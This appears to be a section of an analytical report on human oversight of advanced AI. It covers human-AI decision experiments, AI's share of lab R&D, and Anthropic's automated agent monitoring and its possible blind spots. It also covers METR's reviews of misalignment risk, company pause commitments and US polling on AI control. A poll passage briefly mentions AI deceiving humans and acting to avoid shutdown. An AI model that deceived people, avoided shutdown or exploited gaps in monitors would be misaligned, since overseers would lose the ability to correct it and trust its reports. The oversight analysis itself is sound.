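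The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI. It predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% versus 85%), though Gaudeul and colleagues didn't check this on a separate set of applicants. Following either AI completely would have earned most participants more money. In later interviews with 13 participants, interviewees put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

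Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better, presumably because people couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong. This is a problem for AI companies, which are trying to build models that are better than their own staff.

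However, these experiments mostly measured average performance, and oversight is often meant to prevent rare disasters. An inspector who wrongly rejects ten good designs but catches one that would have killed people has served that purpose despite lowering average performance.

Oversight seems to work better when an error is obvious or people have their own information. The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over from automated cars in dangerous situations and child welfare experts who corrected faulty algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to ignore bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

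Programmers should be in a good position to check AI, because they can run its code and see what happens. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group METR studied 16 programmers doing 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI for each task. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and their tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

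The measured slowdown is out of date. METR has since found evidence that AI has nearly doubled the speed of development at Anthropic, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). But the experiment shows that experts can review AI's work critically and still misjudge its overall effect. A regulator that wants to know how much AI is speeding up a company's research therefore shouldn't rely only on asking its staff.

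None of these experiments took place in a frontier laboratory. Engineers there can repeat an AI agent's experiment, ask a colleague, or use another model to look for faults, and they often learn later whether a result was right. The professionals in the European study worked alone and got no feedback. But an engineer may be checking the work of a model that is better at the task, whereas a banker can understand every line of a loan application.

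The experiments also concern single decisions, such as whom to hire or which code to accept. They can't show whether managers would cancel a profitable model after a worrying test. That depends on the company's incentives and on who has authority over it, which an experiment with volunteers can't reproduce.

### How much AI research is done by AI

Company records give a more direct view of the laboratories, though the companies choose what to measure. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

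At that rate, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take more than 11 hours. Anthropic's engineers must therefore rely heavily on automated tests and other AI systems to check the code, or leave some of it unread.

The company has a separate estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic calculated it:

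1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI had proposed.

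At level 4, an AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. At level 5, it does the whole task without people. Anthropic found that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on over 90%. No measured work had reached level 5. Claude rated its own work, which is an obvious weakness because it might overestimate its contribution or miss what people did outside the written records. A panel of engineers could check its ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks.

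Google DeepMind instead measured the share of code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute. It reported in October 2026 that this share was about 88%, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The data come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
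|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 90% | Code that Claude wrote | Who decided what the code should do |
| Anthropic, about 26% | Research and development work that Claude led | Whether people could still correct the work |
| Google DeepMind, about 88% | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | How much the person understood |

These figures are compatible. Suppose a company makes 100 changes to its code in a day. AI could write every line of 92 of them while people give at least some direction on 88. The company could then truthfully announce both that AI writes 92% of its code and that people are involved in 88% of its changes.

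Google DeepMind also reported no significant acceleration in its overall progress. In November, though, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term in its looser sense, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because AI could be helping a lot but only keeping progress steady as improvements get harder to find.

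Work that AI leads can remain under human control. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run is slow. The agent examines the logs, tests six changes and recommends one. Although the agent led the work, the engineer still has control because they set the goal, can see the test results and can refuse the change. Human authorship doesn't guarantee control, since a person could write every line of a program without knowing that it will damage the model.

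The share of work that AI leads still matters, because it changes what people have to supervise. An engineer directing one agent can ask about every decision, but with 50 agents the engineer has to choose which decisions to look at, and may depend on the agents' own summaries of their work.

### Watching the agents

Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that people directly examine little of this work. According to IT之家, the company analysed over a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. An automated system that checks what an agent is about to do blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or more than 21,000 that month.

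Another automated system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and people then review about 50 of the most urgent, or about one in 2,000.

This could use people's time sensibly, as long as the software puts the serious cases at the top. The figures don't show whether it does. A low rate of blocked actions might mean that the agents behave well or that the system misses a lot. If people also examined a random sample of the other 99,950 records, and Anthropic published the results, outsiders could estimate how many serious cases the ranking misses.

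METR looked at Anthropic's evidence more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was unlikely. Its arguments were that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, the known problems were unlikely to do great harm, and safeguards would probably limit any harm that did arise.

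Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

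METR's reason for agreeing will get weaker as models improve. If people are safe mainly because models have limited abilities, a company needs better safeguards before it builds the next model, or a reliable way to know when models have become too capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but did neither. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the published report would probably have been too optimistic.

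METR had much more access for another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of automating AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written that threshold itself and updated it in the August report. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic warned in its filing for investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

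METR published the two reviews more than three months after the date they covered. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month gap between the coverage date and the August report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could shorten the delay, and they would report incidents and check safety practices.

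### The AI Security Institute's letter

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry. In the letter of 29 November 2026 to the prime minister, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their assessment that there is "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

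According to the letter, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Over a year, the tasks become 2.8 times as long if their length doubles every eight months, and 5.3 times as long if it doubles every five. At the faster rate, they would have become about two-thirds longer between 15 July and METR's November review.

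Cybersecurity is only one ability, and it is easy to test because a break-in either works or fails. The institute has no comparable curve for people's ability to supervise AI, so nobody can calculate when AI's abilities will overtake it. Its technical primer also gives a more cautious account of automated research, in which progress could slow down as well as speed up. The letter is best read as a warning from informed people who are unsure. It can justify preparing for a problem without showing that the problem is inevitable.

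The institute may also lack access to the models it most needs to test. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Critics in the United States have a similar complaint about companies' voluntary commitments. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote that these commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

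### Who can make a company stop

Even if a company learned through perfect monitoring that it should stop, it would still have to choose to do so. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the least careful companies set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also cited the lack of progress on federal safety rules. In its new policy, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports like the one METR reviewed.

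The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of abandoning its promises while racing towards the self-improving AI it warns about. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, thinks Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for laws that require its competitors to do the same. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accuses executives of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that research into recursive self-improvement is a competitive advantage.

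The critics are right that a promise is a weak constraint if the company can delete it when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem. A pause is most likely to be expensive when a company is close to building something dangerous, which is when the promise was supposed to apply. Managers can still decide to pause, but they now have to argue for it each time, while a competitor prepares its next model.

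But the critics don't show that a pause by Anthropic alone would have reduced the risk. If its rivals were six months behind and just as careful, the world would lose little from a six-month pause, and researchers might gain useful time. If they were two weeks behind and less careful, a pause of more than two weeks would mostly change which company was in front. Other companies might also have followed Anthropic's example, which would make the promise more valuable.

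A binding law for every company would avoid the problem, and both sides say they want one. The Future of Life Institute doubts Anthropic's sincerity because the company refused to support an earlier California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

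Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide some independence from commercial pressure. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors. According to Mowshowitz, the trust could also have requested an outside review of the August risk report but did not, and he thought it should do so next time. The trust's powers matter less if it rarely uses them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the trustees were satisfied with the report or reluctant to challenge the managers.

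### When a developer's control counts as a danger

The US government can make a company change course, but in its dispute with Anthropic, the company was trying to restrict the government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

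On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

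Safety rules usually treat a developer's ability to direct, correct or stop its model as a good thing. Suppose an army uses a model to summarise intelligence reports, and the developer discovers that the model sometimes invents locations. Correcting it quickly may save lives. But if the developer can also make the model refuse certain requests, a commander might lose the tool in the middle of an operation because the company disapproves of the operation.

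The government's worry is therefore reasonable in principle, whatever its motives in this case. A private company that can change how an army's software behaves has power over the army, and nobody elected its managers. But the company's restrictions were also a check on the government. If a developer has no say over how the state uses its model, citizens have to rely on courts and legislatures to prevent mass surveillance.

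Separating different powers could reduce some of the conflict. An army could keep a fixed version of a model on its own computers and test every update before installing it, while the developer would have to report any faults it found. This would protect the army from a sudden change by the developer. But nobody outside the army could withdraw a dangerous model, and soldiers might go on using the version that invents locations until their own officials approved the repair.

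## What the public wants when it asks for control

About eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for their government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

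The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) notes that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control. But like Burnham's principle, the question leaves open who should control what. Someone who wants an off switch for chatbots and someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence could both call human control extremely important, so narrower questions reveal more about what people want.

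### Control over AI in one's own life

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults between 9 and 15 June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. For example, a job applicant might want to refuse to be ranked by software, and a patient might want to know whether AI wrote the hospital's letter. A government could guarantee both without affecting how AI models are trained.

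*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, treats the wish for personal control as central. It compares the public to Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps decide when their engines deliver power, even though they are the ones driving. The comparison fits Pew's question well, but it doesn't explain why eight in ten people want the government to act, since a driver who only wanted the engine settings back wouldn't need a regulator.

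Pew had put a similar question to both the public and AI experts in 2024. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had been speakers or authors at AI conferences. Among the public, 55% wanted more control over AI in their own lives, as did 57% of the experts. Yet 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. So people can want more personal control without being pessimistic about AI.

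### The pace of development

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

Other pollsters got similar results with slightly different questions. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from a survey in February, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. Offering an unsure option seems to reduce the "about right" and "too slow" answers more than the "too fast" ones, though the polls were seven months apart. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May.

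How pollsters recruit respondents can matter as much as how they word the questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and leaves out any that let people sign up for the panel themselves. In one such opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. YouGov's panel is also open to volunteers, but its result on the pace of AI is close enough to the others that the general finding looks solid.

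It is much less clear what people want done about the pace, because people with different concerns would all tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast. One person may think so because a new data centre has raised electricity bills, and might want limits on construction. Another may think schools can't keep up, and might want AI introduced more slowly in classrooms. A third may worry that a model might escape its developer's control, and might want a cap on how capable new models can be.

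Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. Of those adults, 47% chose slowing the development of powerful AI, and 30% chose stopping it until someone can evaluate its safety. A large majority therefore wanted to slow or stop development, but neither option had a majority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

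If people had to choose between slowing down and carrying on, slowing down would probably win easily, since most of those who want to stop would presumably prefer it to no change. But people who favor slowing down might disagree about how much is enough. Some of the 47% might be satisfied with the wait between generations that Amodei proposes, while others might think that wait hardly counts as slowing down.

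Questions about regulation also do not always distinguish developing AI from using it. In March 2026, 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate "the use of AI", up from 69% in April 2025, according to an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Few people answering a telephone poll are likely to have had that distinction in mind, so the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on use only if the wording is taken literally.

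### Superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, interviewed online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned the poll. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which does not exist yet. It defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

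The pollster then asked how companies should develop such systems. The sponsor's summary, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides this group into 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, and 30% who would never allow it.

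The 34% want control of the system as a condition for building it, so a convincing technical solution might win them over. The 30% would refuse even then, so whether to build superhuman AI matters more to them than whether its makers could switch it off.

The Future of Life Institute published the poll alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, which makes strong public support a condition for lifting a ban. In the institute's press release, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, but that the institute had, and "they think it's unacceptable." However, the poll covered only two thousand Americans, and slightly more of them set a condition than refused outright. The institute's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the poll's description gave both sides, but some respondents were forming an opinion about superhuman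 AI a few minutes after first hearing of it.

People also rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, and could support more than one. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until companies prove safety had 64%. These figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of people supported both. Someone could want a pause followed by slow development. But the three most popular approaches also included both rules like those for medicines and rules like those for software, although governments regulate medicines and software very differently.

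The answers of people who work in AI are even harder to interpret. Although 52% of them supported unrestricted development, their favourite approach was heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. A general sample of 2,000 can't have included many AI workers, so the exact percentage is unreliable. People also often agree with whatever a pollster proposes.

Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those with high knowledge scores, 72% gave one of the two cautious answers about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. However, people scored higher partly by knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, which is itself a reason for caution.

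### Threats to human survival

In a September poll, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

The words "could potentially" set a low bar. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably be very concerned about it. The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, and 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

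Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it was likely. Saying they "don't care" is probably too harsh, since they may think that no politician can do anything about it, or that rising prices will hurt them sooner. But a government that ignored their fears might lose few votes.

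People may also imagine different dangers. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a notable share of people's written answers about AI mentioned two films. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Giving users perfect control of AI systems would address the second danger but not the first, because a terrorist would have that control too. Addressing the larger group's concern requires some control over who gets a model and what it can do.

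### Making people choose

Some pollsters have asked people to weigh safety against progress in AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% thought the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

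In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, but 57% wanted companies to wait for proof of safety or never build it. Nobody asked how many months' delay to a cancer treatment they would accept. A person could easily choose safety in the abstract but hesitate if a relative were ill.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to testing a choice between policies. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of options. Mandatory safety and security standards won every time they were offered, and leaving AI unregulated always lost. This is better evidence than separate ratings, because people couldn't agree with everything, and it suggests they want binding limits as well as answers and promises from companies. But "standards" is vague, and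 some voters would probably change their minds if they saw a particular standard and its drawbacks. In the same survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though a developer could provide one and still build whatever it liked.

*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is a survey of 1,202 adults that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The program usually gives people a short briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. Large majorities in both parties supported three rules on AI that makes important decisions about people, such as those in health care or banking, as well as two rules on deepfakes and work towards an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. Steven Kull, the program's director, concluded that the public is wary of government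 regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. The rules mostly concern particular uses, so a legislator can't infer from the results whether people would accept a limit on training runs.

In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent five days considering how much accuracy they would give up for AI that could explain its decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. The amount of control they wanted over a system therefore depended on its use. The jurors did not discuss whether companies should build more capable systems, and 36 people can't represent a country, but their answers are more considered than replies to a telephone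 poll.

### Several kinds of control at once

The public seems to want several kinds of control, and many people want more than one. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 66% thought that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making, which could happen even if every system obeyed its instructions. At least 31% therefore accepted both reasons. Concentration of power in whoever builds the technology was also a good reason for 65%, and a better off switch would not prevent it.

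No single rule can satisfy all these demands, though one might help with several. Strict testing before release could catch models that resist correction or help terrorists. It would do little for a person who wants to refuse an AI decision at the bank, or for someone who wants nobody to build superhuman AI.

People are also unsure who should have the power. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, most supported careful development, but voters disagreed about who should regulate it. For superhuman AI, the most popular choices in Bryson Gillette's poll were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Of the top three, only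 national regulators could normally order a company to stop a training run.

Opinion in other countries may be different. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West." This pattern doesn't show what people in Brazil or India think about controlling development, because a less fearful person may still want strict limits. But Burnham needs both countries' governments to agree to the Manchester Compact, and he can't assume that their voters want what Americans want.
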